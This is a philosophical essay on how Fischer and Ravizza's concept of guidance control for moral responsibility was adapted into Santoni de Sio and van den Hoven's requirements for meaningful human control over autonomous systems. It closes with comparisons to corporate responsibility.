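# Guidance control: from a condition for deserving blame to a design requirement for systems

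## What guidance control was for: responsibility, desert and blame

Guidance control is a term from the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed it in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* to name the control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it. They were concerned with individual people and wanted to distinguish those who can properly be praised or blamed from those who cannot. In 2018, two philosophers of technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, adopted the idea as a requirement on whole systems of people, machines and institutions.

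Suppose a host serves her guest a cake with ground hazelnuts in it. She knows he is allergic to them but thinks he makes too much of it, so she says nothing. He spends the night in hospital. He resents what she did, his friends are indignant on his behalf, and they all understandably blame her.

Now suppose that the baker left the nuts off the label and that the host read the label carefully. Philosophers say that the host has an excuse, because she did not know about the nuts and her ignorance was not her fault. She is still the kind of person one can blame, and her guest could blame her for serving the cake if she had ignored a correct label. Or suppose that her three-year-old son hands the guest the cake. Even if the boy has heard that nuts make the guest ill, he has what philosophers call an exemption, because he is not yet someone it makes sense to resent at all.

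The excused host chose, cut and served the cake for her own reasons, so she had full control over what she did and lacked only a piece of knowledge. Her son has at most the beginnings of an ability to see moral reasons and act on them, and guidance control is an account of that ability.

### The agent's own, reasons-responsive mechanism

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state that an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from "the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". This definition has two parts, ownership and responsiveness to reasons. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains that he uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way in which the action came about. Examples include ordinary deliberation and stimulation by a surgeon's electrode in the brain.

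Fischer focuses on the mechanism rather than on whether the person could have acted differently, because he thinks responsibility does not depend on that ability. He illustrates this with two drivers. The first turns right in a car that works perfectly, and could have turned left. The second turns right in a car with a hidden fault that would have made it veer right if he had steered in any other direction. He never tries to, so the fault has no effect, and he guides the car exactly as the first driver does. Fischer says that the second driver has guidance control of the car without "regulative control", the power to make it go elsewhere.

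The driver of the faulty car could at least have tried to go left. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which the agent lacks even that alternative. Fischer gave a version in a 1987 essay, since published in Polish as *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna* (2021). A villain who wants Brown to murder his neighbour has put a device in Brown's brain that would force him to decide to kill if he began to decide against it. The device never intervenes, because Brown deliberates and kills just as he would have without it. Fischer holds him responsible although he could not have done otherwise. A person can also deserve credit in such a case. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997), Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and swims out to save her. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him rescue her anyway, but he never considers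 it, and he deserves credit for the rescue.

So to apply the test, we hold fixed the process that actually led the person to act and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different. Unlike the device, Brown's deliberation would have responded to different reasons. Fischer's larger aim is to keep our standing as responsible agents from depending on whether physicists one day find that the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

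Responsiveness to reasons is not enough for responsibility, because someone else could have implanted it. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Mary, a lifelong supporter of abortion rights, and a surgeon who secretly implants in her a set of preferences opposed to abortion. The new preferences are responsive to reasons, since she would support abortion if she came to see good reason to. In *Replies*, their response to the philosopher Michael Bratman, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) still judge that she is not responsible for acting on these preferences, because they are not yet her own.

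They would become hers if she took responsibility for them. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) gives three conditions for doing so. A person must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that others may fairly respond to her conduct with attitudes such as resentment, and base this view of herself on evidence. People normally come to this view through a moral education, which the boy with the cake has barely started. Fischer was willing to drop the second condition when critics pressed him on it. A weaker point in the theory, as he and Ravizza admit, is that they have no worked-out account of when two actions come from the same mechanism, and rely on what seems natural in each case.

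### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer's 1987 essay considers a demanding answer and an easy one to the question of how responsive the mechanism must be. The demanding answer, strong responsiveness, concerns the nearest situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to act differently. She is strongly responsive if, in that situation, she would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and carry out the choice. Suppose someone thinks it over and gives five per cent of her salary to a charity, but would have found out and kept her money if the charity had been guilty of gross financial fraud. If that is the nearest situation in which she has sufficient reason not to give, her giving is strongly responsive. Responsiveness can fail at any of the three steps. Some people with delusions do not recognise the reasons they have, people with compulsions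 or phobias may recognise a reason but be unable to choose by it, and sometimes a person chooses but cannot act.

Fischer accepts that strong responsiveness is enough control for responsibility but denies that responsibility requires it. The most persuasive example is a man who steals a book from a shop, knowing that it is wrong and that he will be caught. He actually has sufficient reason to refrain and steals anyway, so his conduct is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for the theft, and weakness of will would excuse anyone who sees clearly what they have most reason to do and does something else. But the man knew better and was able to respond to the reasons against stealing, which makes him about as clear a target of blame as there is.

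The requirement also fails for good deeds. Fischer argues that someone who spends an afternoon working for a charity deserves credit for it, even if he would still have volunteered when he ought to have been at home meeting a publisher's deadline. A close fit between conduct and reasons is an achievement, and most responsible people fall short of it. Fischer compares it with what Robert Nozick called tracking value, which Nozick treated as a moral virtue, not a condition of responsibility. The distinction matters here because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also call one half of their requirement on systems "tracking".

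Weak responsiveness requires only that there be some possible situation, however remote, in which the same mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and he does otherwise. Fischer's example is a man who goes to a basketball game. He would go even if he had a deadline that evening, out of weakness, so he is not strongly responsive. But he would stay at home if the ticket cost a thousand dollars, and that one situation makes him weakly responsive. In 1987 Fischer thought weak responsiveness was enough for moral responsibility.

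In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) no longer treat weak responsiveness as enough, and they propose moderate responsiveness, which lies between weak and strong. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the problem with weak responsiveness using a concert ticket. You buy it for $50. At $5 million you would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy, but at $6 million you would not. You pass the test for weak responsiveness, which requires only one situation in which you would respond to such a reason, yet something is badly wrong with your grasp of reasons. They conclude that you are not responsible for buying the ticket unless some story makes sense of the pattern.

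Moderate responsiveness therefore treats seeing reasons and acting on them differently:

- The mechanism must be *regularly receptive*. The situations in which the agent would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- It must be at least *weakly reactive*. There must be at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

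An ordinary concert-goer meets both demands if he would see a ticket price of $5 million or $6 million as a reason not to go, and would stay away in at least one of those cases. So does the book thief, who sees the whole range of reasons against stealing and would surely not have stolen the book if a policeman had been standing next to him. Fischer and Ravizza ask so little of reactivity because they hold that it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many commentators have attacked that claim, and Fischer later said that the main structure of his theory could do without it.

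### Responsible, but not yet to blame

Guidance control is only one condition of responsibility. Fischer keeps to the traditional view that responsibility has both a control component and an epistemic component, which concerns what the agent knows or could have known. The host with the mislabelled cake fully satisfied the control component. Philosophers disagree about what the epistemic component requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* divides the dispute into two debates, one about whether a person must be aware of doing wrong to be blameworthy for it, the other about whether a person must foresee the consequences of their conduct to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza's definition of control does not settle either debate.

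Even someone who meets both conditions may not deserve blame. Fischer and Ravizza write in their replies that "being morally responsible does not entail being blameworthy or praiseworthy". The man at the basketball game is responsible for going, but going merits neither praise nor blame. A note to Fischer's essay gives a graver example, in which a bank clerk hands over money to a robber who threatens to shoot him. If terror gave the clerk an irresistible impulse to obey, he was not responsible. If he kept his head and decided to comply, he may well be responsible for handing over the money, but it does not follow that he deserves blame for it.

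For Fischer, a theory of responsibility identifies the candidates for praise and blame, and a moral theory must then determine which of them to praise or blame, and how much. He has never offered such a moral theory in any detail. He comes nearest in his 2006 reply to critics, where he is inclined to think a person blameworthy if she fails to do what she has sufficient moral reason to do, provided that, for all she knew, she could have done it, and perhaps also that one could reasonably expect her to recognise the reason.

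Everyday speech blurs the distinction between responsibility and blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that "holding responsible" is not a neutral phrase, since people mostly use it when blaming someone. But showing that someone had guidance control is not enough to show that she is to blame. We must also establish, at least, that she knew enough and that what she did was wrong and without justification.

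The distinction between responsibility and blameworthiness also protects the theory from counterexamples, perhaps more than it should. Alfred Mele put to Fischer and Ravizza the case of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire, because he fears fire even more, so he counts as able to react to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza say he is responsible for staying away, because his urge was strong but still resistible, unlike that of a man whose brain someone else is controlling. But they add that they would not be inclined to call him blameworthy. That makes the verdict easier to accept, but it also makes "responsible" mean less. If Fred is responsible for missing the wedding, then knowing that someone had guidance control gives us little help in deciding whether to blame them.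 Fischer seems to have recognised the problem, since in 2006 he said he was open to a stronger reactivity condition, under which people as badly afflicted as Fred would not be responsible.

### Reactive attitudes and desert

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy, and they borrow their account of responsibility from Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for the attitudes with which people respond to one another's conduct, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and respect. On this view, to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of these attitudes. The guest's resentment is a fitting response to the host who knew about the nuts, but the host's son would be the wrong kind of target for it.

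They hold this as a working hypothesis. Fischer lists two rivals. On the "moral ledger" view, a responsible agent is one whose conduct is open to moral judgement, whatever anyone feels about it. On the other, a responsible agent is one whom others may legitimately ask to explain what she did. He does not choose between the views, and claims that guidance control is the right control condition whichever is correct. The responsibility that guidance control makes possible could therefore mean being open to resentment, being open to moral judgement, or owing others an explanation.

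The reactive attitudes are partly a matter of desert. Fischer and Ravizza do not think of them as instruments for improving behaviour. They discuss Phil, another of Mele's characters, who comes to regard responsibility as a useful myth but goes on praising and blaming people because it encourages them to behave. Fischer and Ravizza doubt that Phil can really resent anyone. He can act as if he does, but real resentment, like real punishment and unlike conditioning, involves taking the response to be justified by the person's conduct. That is close to saying that the person deserves it. However, they also say that someone can be an apt target of resentment even when, all things considered, one ought not to resent him, and they leave the theory of when blame is correct for later work.

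Derk Pereboom uses a more definite sense of responsibility, that of basic desert. According to his definition, which Fischer quotes in his *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, an agent is responsible in this sense if, roughly, she would deserve blame for an act she understood to be wrong simply because she did it, with no appeal to the good that blaming her would do or to rules that people might agree on. Pereboom believes that nobody is responsible in this sense. His best-known argument starts from an agent called Plum, whom others manipulate into acting as he does. If Plum is not responsible, and his manipulation does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary causes that determine what people do, then people whose conduct has such causes do not deserve blame either.

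Fischer's answer relies on ownership. As Pereboom reports it in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer agrees that Plum is not responsible when the manipulation is direct and immediate, on the grounds that the mechanism is not Plum's own. But if someone only designed Plum at the start of his life to act as he later does, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible. Pereboom concedes that he had considered responsiveness but neglected ownership.

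So Fischer is willing to defend his conditions using Pereboom's sense of desert. But the definition of guidance control does not use the word "desert". On Fischer's account, guidance control is the control a person would need to deserve blame, if anyone deserves it. Someone could accept the whole account and still share Pereboom's doubts about desert, or justify blame by the good it does.

### Tony, who cannot see that your pain matters

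Todd and Tognazzini raise a problem for the connection between control and blame. A man named Tony slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. He cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you, though he sees that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap Jessica, and likewise for everyone else in the world. He would not recognise your pain as a reason in any possible situation in which the same mechanism operates. Yet his receptivity looks regular, since Fischer and Ravizza allow for some blind spots, and he is reactive, since he sometimes refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. By their definition he has guidance control of the slap, but it seems unfair to blame him for it.

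Fischer and Ravizza might reply that a pattern with such a strange gap is not understandable, so Tony fails the test. But then he fails it whenever that mechanism is at work, so he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain counts against it. On their theory, Tony gets too much blame if he passes the test and too little if he fails it.

Todd and Tognazzini try three repairs. The first treats receptivity, too, as all of a piece, so that anyone who can see one reason can see them all, but people are plainly sometimes blind to some reasons while seeing others. The second holds that a person who can see one reason of a given type can see every reason of that type. This is more believable, but the problem remains, because Tony might be blind only to reasons of one type, those involving pain, and might act when pain is the only reason against what he does.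 The third, which they favour, adds the condition that there is some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the reason that was actually present is present again, and the agent recognises it.

Fischer could instead reply as he did about Fred, that Tony is responsible for the slap but not blameworthy for it, since one could not reasonably expect him to recognise your pain as a reason. He nearly says this already in his 2006 remark about blameworthiness. But whom it is fair to blame would then depend on a theory of blame that he has not written, rather than on his account of control. Todd and Tognazzini's repair seems better for that reason. A mechanism can work well in general and still not be responsive to the consideration that made this particular act wrong, and blame is then unjustified however good the agent's record is elsewhere.

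### The responsibility gap

All these cases involve a person whose control we can examine. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked who is responsible when a machine that learns causes harm. The maker of an ordinary machine can answer for its faults, because the maker decided how it would behave, and the user can answer for misusing it. But if a machine changes its own rules of behaviour while in use, Matthias argued, neither can predict or control its behaviour well enough to fairly bear responsibility for it. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would make choices they could not foresee, the officer who sent it out did not pick its targets, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody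 could justly be held responsible for the deaths, and that it would therefore be wrong to send such weapons to war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took up this problem in 2018, looking for a kind of control that would keep some human being responsible for what an autonomous system does. They modelled it on guidance control, which they recast as a tracking condition and a tracing condition.

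## How a condition on persons became a requirement on systems

The control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were looking for was already called "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Article 36 held that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and "thus" morally responsible for them. Many officials and scholars liked the phrase, but nobody had explained in detail what such control consisted of or why it would make anyone responsible.

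In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to explain such control in a form that engineers could use. They work in a tradition called value-sensitive design, whose followers hold that moral considerations should shape a technology during its design. On this view, a philosopher who wants to influence technology must produce requirements that engineers can build to.

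They argue that control requires more than a human's presence, since a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on decides nothing. It also requires more than a human making a real difference to what happens, since an officer may deliberately launch a weapon whose abilities she has badly misjudged. Passing a law that makes the officer answerable anyway wouldn't solve the problem. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so convicting an officer who lacked them would be unfair and might be difficult.

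### Why they chose a compatibilist theory

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven prefer compatibilism to its rivals because of what each theory implies about machines. Sceptics about free will think nobody is ever responsible, so they have no use for a distinction between good and bad control. Libertarians about free will think responsible people have a special power to escape the influence of earlier causes. Machines lack that power, so a libertarian might conclude that whenever people hand a decision to a machine, nobody is responsible for it.

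That argument is a little hasty, because a libertarian could say that an officer freely chose to send the weapon out and is responsible for what she knew it might do. But the authors have a better reason for preferring Fischer and Ravizza to older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume, who thought it enough for responsibility that a person's own desires cause the act. A man with a severe phobia may stay indoors because of his own desires while a stranger in the street needs his help. He has causal control over what he does, but he can hardly act on the reason to help, even though he fully accepts it. The authors want a theory that distinguishes causal control from the ability to act on reasons, because they think people can have the first kind of control over a machine without the second.

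They add that they take no side in the general debate about free will, and that guidance control is a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". This neutrality would weaken their case more than they admit. If guidance control were not what responsibility requires, a system built to satisfy its conditions might be very good, but there would be no reason to expect it to keep anyone responsible.

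### The machine as part of the mechanism

Guidance control concerns the mechanism that leads to an action, and Fischer and Ravizza mostly had in mind processes inside one person's head. To apply their conditions to a drone or a car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to treat the machine as part of that mechanism. They appeal to philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that the mind can extend beyond the brain. Someone who multiplies large numbers with pencil and paper, for example, arguably does some of the thinking on the paper. Similarly, the process by which a commander attacks a target could perhaps include the drone that picks out the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that, if we regard autonomous systems as part of the mechanisms through which people act, the conditions of guidance control may apply to what people do with them.

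There are reasons to doubt that a drone is part of the mechanism that produces its commander's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of compatibilism, describes the mechanism as a narrow range of the agent's own features, the ones that actually produced the act, and a drone is not a feature of the commander. Fischer also draws fine distinctions between mechanisms of action. If scientists stimulated a man's brain to make him save a drowning child, Fischer would count that as a different mechanism from the man's own decision to save her. By that standard, the commander's decision to launch and the drone's later selection of a target look like two mechanisms, and only the first is the commander's. Using a drone also differs from doing sums on paper, because a person reads the answer before using it, whereas an autonomous weapon may fire before anyone has seen what it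 selected.

We could describe a drone more simply, as Fischer describes the car in his example of the two drivers. The car is a thing the driver controls, not part of what makes him responsive to reasons. We would then ask only how reliable the drone is. But an autonomous system does work that a deliberating person used to do, such as telling soldiers from civilians. If that work goes wrong, it hardly matters how carefully the commander weighed her reasons beforehand. So there is some point in asking whether the commander and the drone together respond to reasons, even if Fischer and Ravizza would not have called them a single mechanism.

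### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate reasons-responsiveness with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While you are in the kitchen making coffee it starts to rain, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and turn off the television, convinced that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but most philosophers would say that you did not know it. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P if:

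1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

You would have believed Federer was champion even if he had lost, so you do not meet condition 3. Nozick says that when someone meets all four conditions, her belief tracks the truth, much as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

The paper applies this to a commander who relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. But it must also track moral reasons. A weapon that detected every child and fired anyway would track the facts but not the moral reasons. If the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, and this changes what the commander has reason to do, the system's behaviour must change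 as well.

Under their tracking condition, people have meaningful control of such a system only if it responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many layers of software and machinery lie between a human being and the final effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add in a note that the machine does not need a general capacity for moral understanding, as long as its behaviour varies with the reasons that matter in its setting.

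Fischer and Ravizza's definition has no equivalent of the words "demonstrably and verifiably." Under their definition, a thief is responsible if he was able to respond to reasons, whether or not anyone can prove it. The tracking condition includes those words, so a system whose responsiveness nobody can check fails it, even if the system would always behave well.

Whether a system tracks a fact can also depend on who is using it. In the paper's example, a cockpit gauge always shows ten per cent more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error but not for a new crew who don't, even though the instrument is the same.

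### Huskies, wolves and snow

A system can get good results without tracking the right thing, as in an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from computer scientists. A program learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. In their telling, it then classifies every new picture correctly. But most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program has learned to detect snow. It would classify a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

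To track the animals, the program would have to label wolves as wolves, and avoid labeling huskies as wolves, across a great variety of possible surroundings. A high score on photographs like the ones it was trained on does not establish that it would. The program is like a shopkeeper who gives the right change, as an honest one would, but only when his customers count it.

The tracking condition concerns what a system would do in situations that may never arise, so a good record is only part of the evidence that a system meets it. The paper accepts that no system will respond perfectly. A probabilistic program can still meet the condition, but someone may have to set a "reasonable threshold" of reliability for a given purpose.

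### What Nozick's conditionals changed

Using Nozick made reasons-responsiveness more demanding as well as more precise. Fischer had compared responsibility with knowledge in 1987 and noticed that responsibility allows a looser connection between reasons and action than knowledge allows between truth and belief. To decide whether someone knows something, we consider the situations where it is false that are most like the actual one. To decide whether someone is responsible, we can consider situations much less like the actual one. The book thief would have stopped for a policeman, which is enough to make him responsible, although he ignored every reason he actually had against stealing. A system that ignored every actual reason in the same way would not be tracking reasons.

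Nozick also tried to extend tracking from belief to action. *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), a Harvard course handout, reconstructs his view as holding that a person's act tracks rightness if it is right, she would not have done it had it been forbidden, and she would have done it had it been required. He concluded that tracking rightness was "something we might be happy to have, but not free will". It would be odd if people acted freely only when they acted well. Tracking therefore suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's purpose if they want to describe a good system, but less well if they want to describe when people are responsible for wrongs.

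### The tracing condition

Philosophers use "tracing" for cases like that of the drunk driver. When he crashes, he may be too drunk to respond to any reason. But he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, so we trace his responsibility back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would excuse the driver and trace responsibility back to the person who drugged him.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to outcomes that many people and machines produce together. Modern airliners have a system that steers them away from other aircraft when a collision is seconds away. Pilots normally defer to it, though they can override it. If a pilot never checked whether the cockpit would allow him to act as he should in an emergency, and then finds that it doesn't, we may trace his responsibility for the accident to the missed check. But he has to rely on engineers,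 inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed him and he was not at fault, we may trace responsibility to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that pilots have a duty to check such systems and that designers have a duty to make the checks possible.

They combine tracing with Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which is a different idea. Ownership concerns whether the mechanism behind an act is the agent's own, and tracing concerns whether she was responsible at some earlier time. The tracing condition that results is that a system's actions should be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one human being involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must:

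- understand, or be in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of using it; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition, which correspond to the first two of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for taking responsibility for a mechanism. Otherwise, it differs considerably from their account. Fischer and Ravizza require a person actually to see herself as those conditions describe, on the basis of evidence, while an engineer can meet the tracing condition merely by being in a position to do so. The tracing condition covers some knowledge as well as control, since knowing what a machine can do is the sort of thing Fischer puts under the epistemic side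 of responsibility.

Oddly, the paper keeps the requirement about other people's reactions, which Fischer was willing to drop. It does so for a practical reason. According to the paper, tracing is not only a way to find someone to blame after an accident, but also requires people "capable and motivated" to prevent it. An engineer who expects others to hold her to account is more likely to be careful. But this is a reason to want such engineers, and it has little to do with whether a mechanism is someone's own.

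### From conditions to design guidelines

The paper turns each condition into a design guideline. To meet the tracking condition, designers should enable a system to respond to the relevant human reasons on enough occasions. They first have to decide which reasons are relevant, whose they are and how much responsiveness is enough. A self-driving car should always obey the traffic laws and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but it need not respond to the laws of war. A robot that works with patients should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

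Designers can also change the surroundings. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, one proposal is to give it a separate lane, so that it never meets any. Changing a person's surroundings would not give them guidance control. Moving a gambler to a town without casinos may stop him gambling, but it does not make him better at responding to the reasons against it. The separate lane helps because guidance control is now a property of the car and the road together.

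Tracing requires designers to consider institutions as well as machines. The people along the chain must be able to do their jobs and must realise that they are responsible for what the system does. For example, before giving drivers the task of supervising cruise control, someone should find out whether they pay enough attention in practice. If they don't, the answer may be better training or a new kind of driving licence.

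### Does the requirement follow?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but to get from Fischer and Ravizza's theory to these guidelines they need something like the following:

1. When an autonomous system causes serious harm, some person ought to be responsible for it.
2. A person is responsible for an outcome only if it comes from a reasons-responsive mechanism of that person's own.
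3. The autonomous system is part of the mechanism that leads to the outcome.
4. So people ought to build the system, and organise its use, in such a way that the whole mechanism is reasons-responsive and some person's own.

The argument also relies on the principle that if something ought to be the case, then whatever it requires ought to be the case too.

Fischer and Ravizza describe what must be true of a person who is responsible. Their theory doesn't support the further claim that someone ought to be responsible. If a brain injury makes a patient strike a nurse, the theory implies that he is not responsible, but not that it would be better if he were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add their own value judgement that human control and accountability deserve protection wherever basic rights such as life and physical integrity are at stake.

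That belief is reasonable but needs to be restricted. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that some harms are accidents for which no one is to blame. If a well-designed car skids on ice that nobody could have foreseen, we may want the manufacturer to investigate and the insurer to pay, but it is hard to see why it would be better if someone were to blame.

Even if we accept that someone ought to be responsible, meeting a necessary condition for responsibility does not make anyone responsible. People need polling stations in order to vote, but building them does not get anyone to vote, and they are of little use without ballot papers. The host with the mislabelled cake had guidance control and still deserved no blame. The authors call tracking and tracing necessary conditions of meaningful human control, and do not claim that they are sufficient. A system could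 therefore satisfy both and still leave nobody to blame, unless people also make sure that the other conditions for blame are met.

Tracing raises a different difficulty for the premise that links responsibility to guidance control. The drunk driver is responsible for a crash that came from a thoroughly unresponsive mechanism, because of what he did earlier. Similarly, a man who rolls a boulder down a hill towards a village is responsible for the deaths it causes, although boulders do not respond to reasons. It seems that someone who knowingly releases an unresponsive machine can also be fully responsible for what it does. If so, responsibility does not require the machine to track moral reasons.

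One possible reply is that the boulder goes where the man wanted it to go, so he and the boulder together respond to his reasons. The paper makes much the same point about a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon in an unlawful attack. But on that reading the tracking condition requires very little of the machine. The more demanding reading, on which a weapon must be able to tell children from soldiers, is much more attractive because we want fewer children to die. We would want that even if it were perfectly clear whom to blame for their deaths.

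Finally, the argument gives us no reason to build the system. If someone ought to be responsible for deaths in war, and a weapon would leave no one responsible, we can satisfy the premises by not deploying it, as Sparrow recommended in 2007. At most, the argument supports a condition that such systems must meet if we build them.

### A capacity and a standard of performance

The requirement on systems differs from the condition on persons in several ways at once:

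| | Guidance control | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| What has the property | One person, acting from her own mechanism | People, machines and institutions taken together |
| What it takes | The capacity to respond to reasons | Behaviour that reliably does respond to them |
| How much is enough | All or nothing: a person has guidance control of an act or lacks it | A threshold that people choose for each purpose |
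| When the question arises | After the act, to find out whether she is responsible | Before the act, to decide how to build and use the system |
| What failure means | The person has an excuse or an exemption | The system has a defect |

The most important change is from a capacity to a standard of performance. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to know whether a person could respond to reasons, because the people we most clearly blame are those who could have responded and didn't. The book thief is one of them. We blame him because he didn't respond, but we would have to excuse him if he had been unable to.

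Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and automatic brakes fail to stop the car, though they were capable of doing so. We would call the brakes unreliable, but we would not consider them more at fault because they could have worked. If anyone is to blame, it is a person who designed, tested or maintained them badly, and we would have to look at what that person knew and did.

Moderate responsiveness would therefore be an inadequate engineering target. A braking system could detect pedestrians in every kind of weather and light but brake for only one in a thousand of them. Its detections would follow a pattern that makes sense, and in at least one situation it would detect a pedestrian and stop. If we set aside whether a detector can really recognise a reason, that is enough to pass the test Fischer and Ravizza apply to people, but no regulator would allow the system on the road.

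Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece" is somewhat plausible for people but false for machines. If the thief would have stopped for a policeman, it is natural to tell him that he could have stopped without one. But the program that recognises huskies on green grass cannot recognise them in snow, and brakes that work on dry roads may not work on wet ones. An engineer who infers from one success that a system can cope in general makes the mistake that the husky example is meant to expose.

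Even strong responsiveness does not quite meet an engineer's needs, because it concerns only the nearest relevant situation and she has to consider many, including some rather unlikely ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven move towards this higher standard without saying that they are departing from Fischer and Ravizza. They describe guidance control itself as requiring a person to recognise strong reasons and act on them in "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", whereas Fischer and Ravizza require such a range only for recognising reasons.

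A good defence of the higher standard is that a person's capacity depends on the reliable performance of her equipment. If a driver's brakes work one time in a thousand, she does not really have the capacity to stop the car, however quickly she reacts. So we can demand performance from the machine for the sake of the person's capacity, and still apply Fischer and Ravizza's condition to the person. This works well for brakes that a driver operates herself. It is less convincing for a weapon that selects its own targets hours after someone launched it, because at that point there is no human decision for the machine to carry out.

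The meaning of failure changes too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that does not track reasons to a person acting under the influence of drugs or a phobia. The comparison holds for behaviour, but the drugged person has an excuse, and it makes no sense to excuse a weapon. A fault in the weapon may instead excuse the officer who had every reason to trust it, and count against the engineer who knew about the fault and said nothing.

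### Corporations, which some philosophers do blame

The philosopher Kendy Hess applied these ideas to something larger than a person before Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014), she argues that some corporations act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own and are morally responsible for what they do. She is answering the objection that a corporation is a puppet controlled by other people.

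Hess thinks a corporation can have its own point of view, made up of commitments that guide what its members do and that need not belong to any one of them. Each department may contribute one step to a decision that nobody makes as a whole. She imagines a company called ACME whose new practices damage the environment. As the costs mount, various employees make small changes, and in time the company may return to its better habits, even if none of them intended that result. Hess thinks this can be a case of the company itself responding to reasons. Her account also includes ownership. She compares forcing a new belief on ACME, against its existing commitments, to brainwashing or hypnosis, and thinks the belief would not be ACME's own.

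Hess keeps the structure of Fischer and Ravizza's theory and changes only the kind of agent. The mechanism is now the corporation's own, and the corporation is to blame. The capacity to respond to reasons is still enough for blame, even if the corporation fails to use it. If ACME could have responded to the damage but carried on regardless, it would be natural on her view to call it culpable, whereas we would call a braking system that failed in this way defective. Hess also allows that employees may be responsible for their own contributions, so blaming ACME does not excuse them.

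The 2018 account requires the system as a whole to respond to reasons, but it requires an individual human being to bear the responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain why one might treat machines and corporations differently. Their working hypothesis is that corporations can respond to moral considerations, while autonomous machines can only form beliefs and pursue aims. On this hypothesis, one can still blame a corporation for a wrong when every employee has an excuse, but one cannot blame a machine even when everyone involved with it has an excuse.

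Kenneth Silver describes a continuing dispute over whether corporations can be to blame, in which some philosophers think that a firm is just a collection of individuals, or that it is the wrong kind of thing to blame. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a note in the *William & Mary Law Review Online*, goes further, arguing that corporations have no minds and therefore no free will, and that no satisfactory theory justifies the criminal liability the law imposes on them. Both sides of this dispute are asking Fischer and Ravizza's original question, whether an agent is the kind of thing that can be responsible, and not how reliable a corporation should be.

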